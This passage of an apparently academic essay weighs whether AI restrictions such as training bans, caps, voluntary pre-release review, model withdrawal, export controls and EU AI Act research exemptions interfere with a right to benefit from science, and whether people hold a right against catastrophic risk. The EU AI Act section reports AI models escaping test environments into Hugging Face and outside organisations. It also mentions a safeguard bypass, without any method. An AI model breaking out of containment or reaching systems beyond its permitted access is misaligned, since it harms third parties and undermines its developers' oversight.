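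The argument is weaker for the patient than for you, because your neighbour had chosen to help you in particular and was ready to leave. Suppose instead that the stranger had locked up a man on his way to sign the lease for a new pharmacy. Thousands of people might have bought medicine there one day, and some of them may now go without. It would be an exaggeration to say that the stranger had interfered with each of them. The developers are more like the pharmacist than the neighbour. They are building a general tool, they have never heard of the patient, and other people would have to turn the tool into a cure. So "failure to help" is too weak a description of the ban, but the ban interferes with the patient only slightly, and Andreessen's word is much too strong.

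### Hristozov v. Bulgaria

The facts of the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hristozov and Others v. Bulgaria* (2012) are closer to the neighbour's offer. Nine of the ten applicants had terminal cancer, and the tenth was the mother of one of them. Conventional treatments had failed, would not have worked or were not available in Bulgaria. A Canadian company developing an experimental product called MBVax Coley Fluid was willing to give it free of charge to a private clinic in Sofia in return for data on how each patient responded.

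No country had authorised the product, although the company said that several allowed doctors to use it on compassionate grounds. Bulgarian rules let patients use a medicine not authorised in Bulgaria only if another country had authorised it, so the medicines agency refused the requests. One of the patients, Petar Petrov, went to Germany and received the product seven times, but came home when he could no longer afford to stay. He and three others died before the judgment.

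The Bulgarian patients were not asking for public funding, so money was not the obstacle, as it is in most disputes about health care. In 1995, for example, the English Court of Appeal refused to overturn a health authority's decision not to fund experimental treatment for a terminally ill child, because judges could not decide how best to spend a limited budget.

The patients relied partly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, including choices about one's own medical treatment. Both sides argued this claim in terms of interference, although the Court's questions to them, which appear on the legal research site Lexploria, had referred to a positive obligation. In paragraph 117 of the judgment, the Court replied that the point was "not so clear-cut". The refusals could be an interference because they curtailed the patients' choice of treatment,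 or the complaint could be that the state had failed to provide suitable rules for people in their position, which would concern a positive obligation. The Court declined to choose between these descriptions, saying that under either one it had to ask whether the state had struck a fair balance between the individual and the community.

The Court accepted that the patients had a stronger interest than other people in trying untested treatments. It weighed this against three public interests: protecting vulnerable patients from products that might harm them, preventing people from bypassing the authorisation system, and keeping patients enrolling in clinical trials. It saw a clear trend in Europe towards allowing exceptional use of unauthorised medicines but no agreement on the details, so it left Bulgaria wide discretion. It voted four to three that Bulgaria had not violated Article 8, and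 five to two to reject the claims based on the right to life and the prohibition of inhuman treatment.

Judge De Gaetano, joined by Judge Vučinić, argued in dissent that the patients were asking the state to "get out of the way". He thought narrower rules would have been enough, such as requiring doctors to explain the risks and officials to check that the possible benefits justified those risks. In a separate dissent, Judge Kalaydjieva also denied that the patients were asking for a new positive obligation. She observed that the state allowed such patients to have morphine, and that nobody had argued that the new product was more dangerous or less effective.

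The dissenters had the stronger argument about classification. Any prohibition can be described as a failure to provide an exemption from it. A government that closes a newspaper has also failed to provide rules under which it may publish, but nobody would treat the editor's complaint as a request for assistance. The Bulgarian patients had a willing supplier and a clinic, but the law blocked the treatment.

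The patients might still have lost if the majority had called the refusals an interference. The Court says it analysed an earlier case, *S.H. and Others v. Austria*, as an interference, and it gave Austria wide discretion there too. Classification may matter more under the Covenant, where limitations must satisfy Article 4 but slow progress need not. If the UN Committee followed the European approach and asked whether the state had struck a fair balance, whether or not it had interfered, a patient would gain less from proving interference.

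### Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach

American patients briefly had more success in May 2006, when three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Abigail Alliance, a group seeking access to experimental drugs. The majority held that terminally ill patients had a constitutional right to decide whether to take an unlicensed drug that was in the later phases of testing and that its producer was willing to supply. They relied partly on the tort of interference with rescue, a legal wrong that closely resembles blocked aid.

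The D.C. Circuit then reheard *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. Von Eschenbach* (2007) with all its judges and reversed the decision by eight votes to two. The majority found no fundamental right to experimental drugs "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". According to a later summary by the European Court of Human Rights, the majority held that doctrines such as interference with rescue protect only "necessary" life-saving measures. Nobody had shown that the drugs were safe, let alone necessary for prolonging life. Judge Rogers, joined by Chief Judge Ginsburg, accused the majority of "a stunning misunderstanding of the stakes", in a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In 2008 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

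The majority denied that access to an unproven drug counts as a rescue, but it did not deny that blocking a rescue can wrong the person who needed it. This is close to Hanser's condition that a rescue must be in the offing. The patient is in a worse position than the Alliance, because the drugs in that case had at least passed limited safety trials and their makers had something to supply. Even the May 2006 ruling would not have covered a medicine that nobody has invented.

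The law treats people who withdraw their own help differently, as a case from the same spring shows. Participants in a clinical trial asked for an order requiring the drug company Amgen to keep giving them its drug after the trial ended. The order was refused, and another federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2006. Amgen was like McMahan's firefighter, who may take back his own net, whereas the Alliance was complaining that the government stopped other people from helping.

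### Who bears the risk

The drug cases also differ from the training ban in who bears the risk, which matters more than the difference in the state of the medicine. The Bulgarian patients would have borne most of the risk. They knew the product might harm them and were willing to take the chance because they were dying. Other people faced only indirect risks, such as a weaker system for testing drugs. If a more capable AI model causes a catastrophe, most of the victims will be people who never agreed to its training, and a patient can accept the danger only for herself.

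This weakens her case even with the judges most sympathetic to the Bulgarian patients. Judge De Gaetano defended an informed choice of treatment provided that it did not "negatively impinge upon another's life or health". A choice that depends on training dangerous models may not meet that condition, so someone could agree with his entire dissent and still support the ban.

Besides giving the state a good reason to interfere, the risk to others may mean that the patient never had a claim against this kind of interference. Woollard imagines a rescue worker driving two badly injured men, Alistair and Bryan, to hospital. A boulder blocks the road, and she can get through in time only by pushing it down the slope, where it will crush a third man, Charlie. Most people think it would be wrong for her to do this, even to save two lives. If a police officer stops her from pushing the boulder, he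 blocks aid to Alistair and Bryan, and they die. But it is hard to see what complaint they could have against him, since she was not entitled to save them in that way.

If training the banned models would wrong the people it endangers, the patient is in the same position as Alistair and Bryan. If not, she is closer to the patients in Bulgaria, although her cure is much further away. The boulder was certain to kill Charlie, but a training run exposes people to a risk of death that may be small and nobody knows how to measure. Whether the patient has a complaint therefore depends partly on whether exposing people to such a risk without their consent itself wrongs them.

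## Which reading fits which kind of AI restriction?

For the patient, a ban on training more capable models is one of the hardest AI restrictions to classify. Other restrictions remove models that people already use or delay finished models by a few weeks. Three questions help to sort all these restrictions.

- *Whom does the restriction stop?* If it stops the person who is complaining, she can point to an interference with herself. If it stops only somebody who might have helped her, she has at best a case of blocked aid.
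- *Does the benefit already exist?* People can name what they lose when a working model disappears. Nobody can do that for a cure that a future model might have found.
- *Is the state acting or declining to act?* A state acts, in the sense that matters here, when it stops other people. It declines to act when it withholds only its own help, even if it has to sign something to do so, as when it cancels a grant.

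The negative reading fits best when a state stops the complainant from using something that exists, and the positive reading when the state stops nobody. Many real measures fall between these two cases.

| Restriction | Whom does it stop? | Does the benefit exist? | Is the state acting? | Reading that fits better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or cap on training | Developers and researchers | No | Yes | Negative for researchers, only weakly so for patients |
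| Voluntary government access before release | Nobody, unless officials apply pressure | Yes, but the public does not have it yet | Only if officials apply pressure | Positive if truly voluntary, otherwise negative |
| Forced withdrawal of a model | The company and its users | Yes, and people are using it | Yes | Negative |
| Export controls | Exporters and their foreign customers | Usually | Yes | Negative, if the state owes foreigners anything |
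| Ban on selling a model or on a particular use | Sellers and users | Usually | Yes | Negative |
| Refusal to fund research or computing | Nobody | Usually not | No | Positive |
| A company's decision not to release | Nobody | Yes, inside the company | No | Positive |

### Caps on training

A cap, unlike a ban, lets development continue at a slower pace. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed a long slowdown. Its *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look*, the two countries would agree to a "verified slowdown", and companies in several countries would scale up slowly instead of racing in secret.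 The companies would be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

A cap falls under the negative reading, as a ban does, even though people would still get better AI every year. A developer who could train a larger model today, but is not allowed to, has the same complaint under either restriction. The patient's claim under the positive reading is weaker under a cap than under a ban. A state with a cap can point to a growing supply of new applications, so she will find it harder to show that it is not taking adequate steps under Article 2(1).

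The length of the delay probably matters more to her. A one-year ban may delay her cure by a year, but if a cure is delayed from 2031 to 2040, many patients who would have lived to receive it will die first. The longer delay makes the loss much greater, but it does not turn a failure to provide into an interference.

Kokotajlo told Semafor that anyone who wants to benefit from AI-driven growth needs to avoid the risks. That may well be true of humanity as a whole, but it is a weaker answer to a patient who will die in 2035. She won't live to share in the growth that the delay protects, so the delay helps her only if a catastrophe would otherwise have killed her sooner.

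The treaty drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit what a researcher may investigate as well as the size of her models, so the negative reading fits her complaint even better. Today's users would keep access to current, safe applications.

### Voluntary review before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers of the most advanced models would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Officials would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covers. Taft's *President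 Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

If a company's agreement to delay a release is really voluntary, the state has not stopped anyone. Under the negative reading, customers then have no more complaint against the government than if the company had delayed for marketing reasons. The positive reading does not help them much either, because it would be hard to argue that the state owed them a new model this month rather than next.

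However, an analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because companies that refuse risk national security scrutiny and reputational damage. A court that looked at practical effects, as the Inter-American Court did in *Artavia Murillo*, would treat a request that no company dares to refuse as a restriction, even if no law required compliance. The best evidence of whether companies can refuse would be how officials treat the first one that does.

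Even then, the loss would usually be small. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the review could delay businesses' access to new capabilities. Such a business can name the model it is waiting for and the company that built it, which the patient cannot do. This makes its complaint easier to prove than hers, but the complaint is normally much less serious.

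In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied conducting oversight of AI models, saying it would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". This objection appeals to the freedom of speakers and developers rather than to everyone else's right to share in what they produce.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government imposed a much less voluntary restriction. The Commerce Department directed the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. Its other models stayed available. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated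 export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reports that the department ended the directive on 30 June, and Bove (2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5.

This is the easiest case for the negative reading. By Anthropic's account, it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and they lost it overnight. These users were worse off whether we compare them with how they were the day before or with how they would have been without the directive. If the United States had ratified the Covenant, users could also have called the directive a retrogressive measure.

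The position of American customers is less obvious, because the directive covered only foreign nationals. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. and disabled the models the same day, so it probably had little time to find a way to cut off only foreign nationals. If so, the government should have expected Americans to lose access too. It could fairly blame Anthropic for cutting them off if the company could easily have told the two groups apart and didn't bother.

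Foreign nationals have a further complaint, because the UN Committee says the right includes enjoying the benefits of science without discrimination. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Washington feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could misuse advanced models. That is a much stronger reason to keep the models from foreign spies than from a Canadian dentist or Anthropic's own foreign employees.

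Still, most users could switch to another model, and the suspension lasted less than three weeks. The interference was clear but fairly minor for most people, though someone whose treatment depended on Fable 5 would have had a serious complaint. A state may do far more harm without interfering with anyone, for example by neglecting to build a clinic for a poor region.

Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger, and that a narrow way of getting around a model's safeguards should not justify recalling such a widely used product. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". These objections resemble Article 4's requirements that a limitation have a basis in law and be proportionate, but Anthropic did not mention the right to benefit from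 science. It had little reason to cite the Covenant in a country that has not ratified it, and its users were better placed to claim a share in the benefits of science.

### Export controls

The directive to Anthropic was an export control that also cut off domestic customers. Other export controls restrict only foreigners. A state that has ratified the Covenant might, for example, forbid its developers from installing their most capable models on servers abroad but still let foreigners use them through websites.

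A hospital in Kenya wants to run one of the models on its own servers so that patients' records never leave the building, and the developer is happy to sell it a copy. If the state refuses permission, this is an almost pure case of blocked aid, because only the refusal prevents the sale. The hospital could still use the model through a website, so it would lose control over its data more than access to the technology.

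It is less clear that the exporting state owes the hospital anything, because states owe most of their human rights duties to people in their own territory or under their control. No state has the resources to meet a positive duty to supply AI to every hospital in the world, but any state could meet a negative duty not to obstruct willing suppliers. The Committee's rule against obstructing scientific collaboration across borders gives the negative duty some legal support, although buying a product is not the same as collaborating.

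Foreigners depend on the negative reading more than citizens do. If a citizen of the exporting state loses the argument about interference, she can still say that her government should provide more, but the Kenyan hospital would have to ask the Kenyan government for that.

If the controls interfere with a right, the exporting state would also have to justify them under Article 4. Preventing misuse could promote the general welfare, but keeping a lead over a rival country would be much harder to defend.

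### When the state stops nobody

A state that refuses to pay for AI research, or to build computers for universities, leaves everyone free to do the work with other money. The positive reading fits this case almost by definition, because a researcher who cannot afford computing time has a complaint only if the state had a duty to provide it.

Some refusals are harder to classify. If a state denies a company permission to build a data centre with the company's own money, it is stopping the company, not just declining to help, so the negative reading fits better. If it gives grants only to laboratories that promise not to train large models, it is attaching a condition to its own help, which a laboratory with other funding can turn down. A laboratory without other funding may have no real choice, but the positive reading still fits better because the state has not stopped anyone else from funding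 it.

The positive reading can sometimes give people a strong claim. A state that shut down its national AI laboratories would be withdrawing only its own help, but it would probably face the strong presumption against retrogressive measures. A patient might therefore have a better legal case against that closure than against the training ban, even though only the ban stops others from helping her.

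A company can also withhold a model without a state order. For example, a developer might cancel the release of a finished model because it failed the company's own safety tests.

When a company withholds a model that failed its safety tests, people who had been waiting for it lose what they would have lost if a government had banned its release. On the negative reading, they have no complaint, because the company only declined to share something of its own. On the positive reading, they could at most complain that the state didn't make the company release the model. That demand would be odd for a model that failed its safety tests, but less odd if a company were hiding a cure to keep prices high, as the Chamberlen family hid its forceps.

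Who made the decision matters under the negative reading, even though the users are equally badly off either way, because a company's freedom to withhold its product is part of the freedom that this reading is supposed to protect. If people had a claim to every finished model, developers would have no liberty to keep one back. The classification would change if the company had cancelled the release because officials threatened it.

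### The EU's exemption for research

The European Union's AI Act treats researchers and companies differently. The current text of Article 2 exempts an AI system or model if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which its makers "specifically developed" it and put it into service. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Recital 25, an explanatory passage reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives respect for "freedom of science" as one of the reasons.

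These provisions protect research more than marketing, which fits because the case for a freedom to investigate is stronger than the case for a freedom to sell. They also leave companies largely free to do the training that the patient's hopes depend on. The Act therefore mostly restricts models that already exist, so users can identify what they are missing.

The exemption's scope is less clear. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the scientific exemption is narrow, because the words "specifically" and "sole" exclude any model with a second purpose. A company that uses its own model to help build its next product would probably not qualify. The Act never defines scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU rules on chemicals. Under those rules, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance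 a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant.

The emphasis on controlled conditions applies well to AI, but the emphasis on scale does not, since researchers may have to train a large model to answer scientific questions about large models. Pistillo also notes that EU data protection law interprets scientific research broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. The exemption may therefore cover more than the comparison with chemicals suggests.

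The limits of the exemption became a practical problem in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar incident at Google. The European Commission's AI Office, which gained powers to enforce the Act against such developers on 2 August, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office had found the documents they provided voluntarily insufficient.

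Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who says it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escapes during development. An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission went further in telling Soares that the duties of providers of advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run.

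The Act's wording favours Scannell's argument about a model that nobody outside the company was meant to use. The exception for testing in real-world conditions does not obviously help the Commission, because it is meant for planned trials outside the laboratory, not escapes. But the Commission has other arguments. The exemption for work before marketing would not cover a model that had already been on sale in the EU, and a company that uses an unreleased model for its own work may have put it into service. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models kept in-house are out of scope, and points out that a research model used only inside OpenAI had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident.

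Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

However the Act is interpreted, the reasons for protecting research do not extend to tests that break into other people's computers. The researcher is free to find things out, but the staff of Hugging Face never agreed to take part in her experiment. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could require restrictions on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Under a containment rule like this, scientists could still investigate nearly all of their questions, which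 makes the rule much easier to justify than a ban on training.

### Moratoriums on particular uses

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2024. Article 16(4) requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The duty is only to assess, so a state that assesses the need for a ban and decides against one has complied.

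Article 16(4) is about uses, whereas the training ban is about capability. Suppose a state bans employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions. The negative reading fits an employer's complaint, because the state is stopping people from using technology that already exists. But few people would have much sympathy for the employer, because the ban protects the workers' rights. The patient would rarely have reason to object to such a ban, since developers could still build models and doctors could still use them for medicine.

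Under Article 3(3), parties also need not apply the Convention to research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption deals with escaped agents more directly than the AI Act does. A state could assess whether a test was dangerous to people outside it before anything escaped, and nobody would have to decide whether a company had put a model into service by losing control of it.

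## Is the right not to be exposed to catastrophic risk itself a negative right?

Supporters of the training ban can answer the patient that they have a right not to be exposed to catastrophic risk without sufficient justification, and that the state should enforce it. The patient may reply that they are making a positive demand for the state's protection, whereas she asks only that the state not interfere with people willing to help her. If negative duties are usually stricter than positive ones, her claim has an initial advantage.

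Her reply is at best half right, because the risk right is negative or positive depending on the duty-bearer.

- Against a company that trains dangerous models, the claim is "do not endanger me". The company could comply by doing nothing, so its duty is negative.
- Against a state that regulates the company, the claim is "stop them from endangering me". The state has to pass laws, inspect data centres and punish offenders, so its duty is positive.
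- Against a state that trains dangerous models itself, the claim is again "do not endanger me", and the duty is negative.

Supporters of the ban therefore have a negative claim against the developers as well as a positive claim against the state. But the negative claim exists only if a developer can wrong people just by endangering them. If people have a right only against harm, a developer that trains a dangerous model violates no one's rights unless the model harms someone.

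### Risks that come to nothing

Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man, but the chamber is empty and the man never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, points out that this has the usual marks of a rights infringement even though it did no harm. No amount of pleasure could justify it, a bystander could have used force to prevent it, and the state could punish it.

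The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson was less sure that people have a right against risk. In her essay "Imposing Risks" (1986), she imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She holds that she was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. Critics answer that these claims cannot both be true, since she caused the death by turning on the stove.

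The stove case raises the question of whether to judge a risky act by its actual outcome or by the outcome people could expect. Thomson suggested, without endorsing the idea, that it is hard to see what is wrong with judging by the actual outcome. On that view, a developer whose reckless training run turns out well has wronged nobody.

A right that applies only after someone is harmed works for ordinary accidents, because a court can wait to see who was hurt and make the culprit pay. It is useless for a catastrophe that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to bring a claim. This doesn't prove that the right applies earlier, but it gives people who fear such a catastrophe good reason to want one that does.

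In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) defends the "Risk Thesis" that everyone has a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. Most people already believe that a scientist may not expose you to high levels of radiation without your consent, that you may sometimes use force against a person who is endangering you, and that governments may punish some people for creating dangers. McCarthy argues that the Risk Thesis best explains these beliefs. Consent, self-defence and punishment are central to rights, so it would be surprising if risk had nothing to do with rights.

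In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek argues that a person put at risk loses options, and with them some of her autonomy, even if the risk never causes harm. Suppose somebody buries a mine in a field that you cross every day, and you never step on it. You are unhurt, but you have fewer safe ways across the field, and somebody else made that choice for you.

In *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm*, Rowe questions whether this loss is a harm. The account also fits a mine better than it fits an AI catastrophe. The mine makes only one path dangerous, whereas a small chance of a worldwide catastrophe makes every path very slightly more dangerous, so it is hard to name an option that such a risk takes away. The account is more convincing if the risk is large, because people would then have nowhere safe to go.

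A developer might also say that a model that was never going to escape closed off nobody's options. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, Oberdiek holds that risk depends on the evidence rather than on how things turn out. The relevant evidence is what a reasonable person would have after investigating with reasonable care. So a developer that skips its safety tests cannot plead ignorance of what they would have revealed, but one that tests carefully and misses a danger nobody could have found has not imposed a risk in Oberdiek's sense.

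### Does the right forbid driving?

The standard objection to a right against risk is that it would forbid almost everything. Every driver slightly endangers the people she passes, and anyone who makes toast might burn down the building. Holm calls this the "Paralysis Problem" in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*. An AI developer can use it to argue that a right strong enough to forbid a training run would also forbid ordinary activities such as driving.

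One possible response is that people have a right only against high risks. This would permit driving and making toast, but it gives strange results when an act endangers many people. McCarthy imagines a man with a noxious chemical who could pay to dispose of it safely but would rather dump it. Dumping it in a pond would expose one neighbour to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, while dumping it in a river would expose a million people to a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 each. The table also includes a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. The risks to the people along the river are treated as independent.

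| Act | Risk to each person | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumping in the pond | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 |
| Dumping in the river | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 63% | 1 |
| Training run | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 |

If a "high" risk begins at 1 in 100,000, only the pond counts as an infringement of anyone's rights, although it has by far the fewest expected deaths. Catastrophic risks are the kind that a threshold on each individual's risk would miss. McCarthy would count a separate infringement for every person endangered and add these up, though he admits that nobody has a clear theory of how rights add up.

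His own answer to the driving objection is that rights are not absolute. If you are on holiday and I need a little of your medicine to save my life, I may take it, though I infringe your right and must compensate you later. Roughly, an infringement is permissible if its benefit sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. For a risk, the burden is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of a 100-unit harm counts the same as a certain harm of one unit. A drive in the country imposes a tiny burden on the people along the road, so a modest benefit justifies it. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation imposes such a large burden that, outside cases like self-defence, no benefit would justify it.

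The risk right includes the words "without sufficient justification," so driving with sufficient justification does not even infringe it. McCarthy would think this less helpful than it looks, because a right not to be endangered impermissibly cannot explain when endangering people is impermissible. We would still need a standard for what counts as sufficient justification.

Smith objects that McCarthy makes rights too easy to override. If making toast infringes the neighbours' rights and wanting toast is enough to justify it, a right counts for very little. McCarthy also has trouble distinguishing a country drive from Russian roulette with one bullet in a million chambers, because the risk and the pleasure could be the same in both. He suggests that the roulette player intends to impose the risk, while the driver only foresees it.

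That suggestion would help AI developers, none of whom intends a catastrophe, but Smith gives a good counterexample. Suppose a man's toaster is broken, and somebody offers to make him toast if he plays Russian roulette on his neighbour with a very small chance of harm. The man only wants breakfast and has no wish to endanger his neighbour, but playing for toast is hardly better than playing for fun. Good intentions do not excuse a willingness to endanger people for a trivial reward. Developers therefore have to appeal to the rewards of their work, which are not trivial, rather than to their intentions.

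Smith himself proposes that people have a right against harms that would be a *normal* result of an act, meaning harms that would need no special explanation. The bullet has to be in one of the chambers, however many there are, so the neighbour's being shot would need no special explanation. A fatal toaster fire would need one, perhaps faulty wiring and a broken alarm.

It is unclear which of these a catastrophe from a training run would resemble. Developers can argue that several safeguards would have to fail first, as with the toaster. Their critics can argue that if nobody knows how to make such a model reliably safe, its misbehaviour needs no more explanation than the position of the bullet. The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face gives the critics some support, though it fell far short of a catastrophe. Smith's test improves on using probability alone, but people who disagree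 about how AI fails will disagree about what it forbids.

Driving and training AI also differ in a simpler way, which is who benefits. Most people who bear the risks of traffic also travel by road or eat food that came by road. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson makes this kind of mutual advantage a condition of acceptable risk. An AI catastrophe could kill people who have no internet connection and have gained very little from AI.

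Each of these replies has difficulties, but together they answer the objection. A right against risk need not forbid driving to work. Accepting these replies, however, means that nobody can condemn a training run just by showing that it creates some risk.

### Forbidding a risk or paying for it

A society that accepts a right against risk could enforce it by letting people take risks and making them pay for any damage, or by forbidding the risky acts. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Nozick (1974) argued that a community may forbid an act that only might harm others, but must compensate anyone the ban disadvantages. If it forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, for example, it may owe him something towards taxis. It would owe nothing to a man it stops from playing Russian roulette on strangers, because that is not an important part of normal life.

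Nozick needed this principle to defend the state. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, he had to show that a dominant protection agency could stop people from enforcing their rights privately without violating those rights. He argued that private enforcement exposes everyone else to serious risks and fear, so the agency may forbid it if it pays compensation.

Critics have attacked Nozick's argument from the start. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, called his view of risky acts "radically mistaken", and Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that his defence of the state fails at every step. But one can reject Nozick's theory of the state and still accept his narrower point that a payment may be the fair price of a precaution.

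Letting developers go ahead and pay afterwards does not work for a large enough catastrophe, because a company could not compensate the dead, and a disaster much smaller than extinction could bankrupt it. The remaining options are to prohibit development or to impose conditions strict enough to make the danger very small. Both raise the question of whom to compensate. Nozick would compensate the people whom the rule stops from acting. A ban does not stop the patient from doing anything, so she would receive nothing, although she may lose much more than the developers.

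### The right to life

Human rights law addresses the right not to be exposed to catastrophic risk through the right to life, which Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. The main guidance is *General comment No. 36* by the UN Human Rights Committee, which is separate from the committee that interprets the right to benefit from science.

According to paragraph 7, states must refrain from conduct that arbitrarily takes life, a negative duty, and exercise due diligence to protect people from private parties, a positive duty. Both duties extend to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state may violate Article 6 even if nobody dies, whereas the view that Thomson found hard to refute would require the harm to occur first. Paragraph 18 applies the duty to protect to threats from private persons and entities, and paragraph 21 limits it to reasonable measures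 that do not impose disproportionate burdens on the state.

Under paragraph 22, a state must also ensure that companies on its territory act consistently with the right to life of people abroad, if the effect on them is direct and reasonably foreseeable. Foreigners therefore have a stronger claim under the right to life than under the right to benefit from science. If the model the Kenyan hospital hoped to buy endangered its patients, they could cite a duty that the UN Human Rights Committee has expressly extended across borders.

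Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply international human rights law to the danger that AI could cause human extinction. They first consider the negative side of the right to life and find that it offers limited protection. International human rights law binds states, so a private developer has no legal duty under it to take precautions. Under UN principles, businesses should respect human rights, but they are not legally obliged to. A claim not to be endangered therefore has no force under treaty law against the companies that build the models, unless a state writes it into its own legislation.

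Druzin and colleagues therefore rely on the positive duty. They argue as follows.

1. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats, including those that private companies create.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state from acting.
3. AI may threaten everyone's life, although experts disagree about how likely this is.
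4. Therefore states must regulate AI development now, without waiting for proof.

In practice, a state would have to keep assessing the danger and set up a system of licensing and supervision. Druzin and colleagues do not specify the rules, and their argument does not require a ban.

The second step is the most doubtful. They concede that states do not all understand the precautionary principle in the same way, and that on a weaker reading the principle permits regulation but does not require it. In 2010 the International Court of Justice refused to treat the principle as reversing the burden of proof.

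Past cases are also harder to apply to AI than they seem. In *Osman v. United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person. Druzin and colleagues answer that the Court drops this requirement for dangerous activities, such as running a rubbish tip or a reservoir near people's homes. But people already understand how those activities kill. In the case about the tip, experts had warned of a methane explosion before one killed 39 people. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which the Human Rights Committee took seriously a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away, but found no violation of the right to life.

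They also treat proportionality too quickly. They say that medical research could never justify AI development if the unintended result were human extinction. This is true, but it weighs the benefits against certain extinction, and a developer has to justify only the risk of it. People regularly accept small risks of terrible outcomes.

Even if these objections succeed, Druzin and colleagues have shown that a state that wants to regulate AI can present regulation as a serious attempt to protect life. Their case that a state breaks the law by doing nothing is weaker.

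Bajgar and Horenovsky would address the gap in the law by placing duties on the organisations that develop AI as well as constraints on the systems themselves. They start with negative rights that already have wide support, because binding international rules need broad agreement. To decide which plans an AI system must discard, they propose that an act complies with human rights if and only if a designated system of adjudication would judge that it does. The AI system would learn to predict those judgments.

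The driving objection becomes an engineering problem here. An AI system that rejected every plan with some chance of hurting someone would never do anything, so the adjudicators would have to decide how much risk is too much. The proposal also constrains what a finished system does, but the patient's dispute is about whether a company may create the system. A company could endanger people by training a model that has not yet learned to respect anybody's rights.

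### Two German rulings

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has ruled twice on how much catastrophic risk a state may allow. Its *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) concerned a fast-breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that produces more fissile material than it uses. A man who owned a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the reactor's licence revoked. The lower court thought parliament should have set more specific rules for a technology with such serious consequences.

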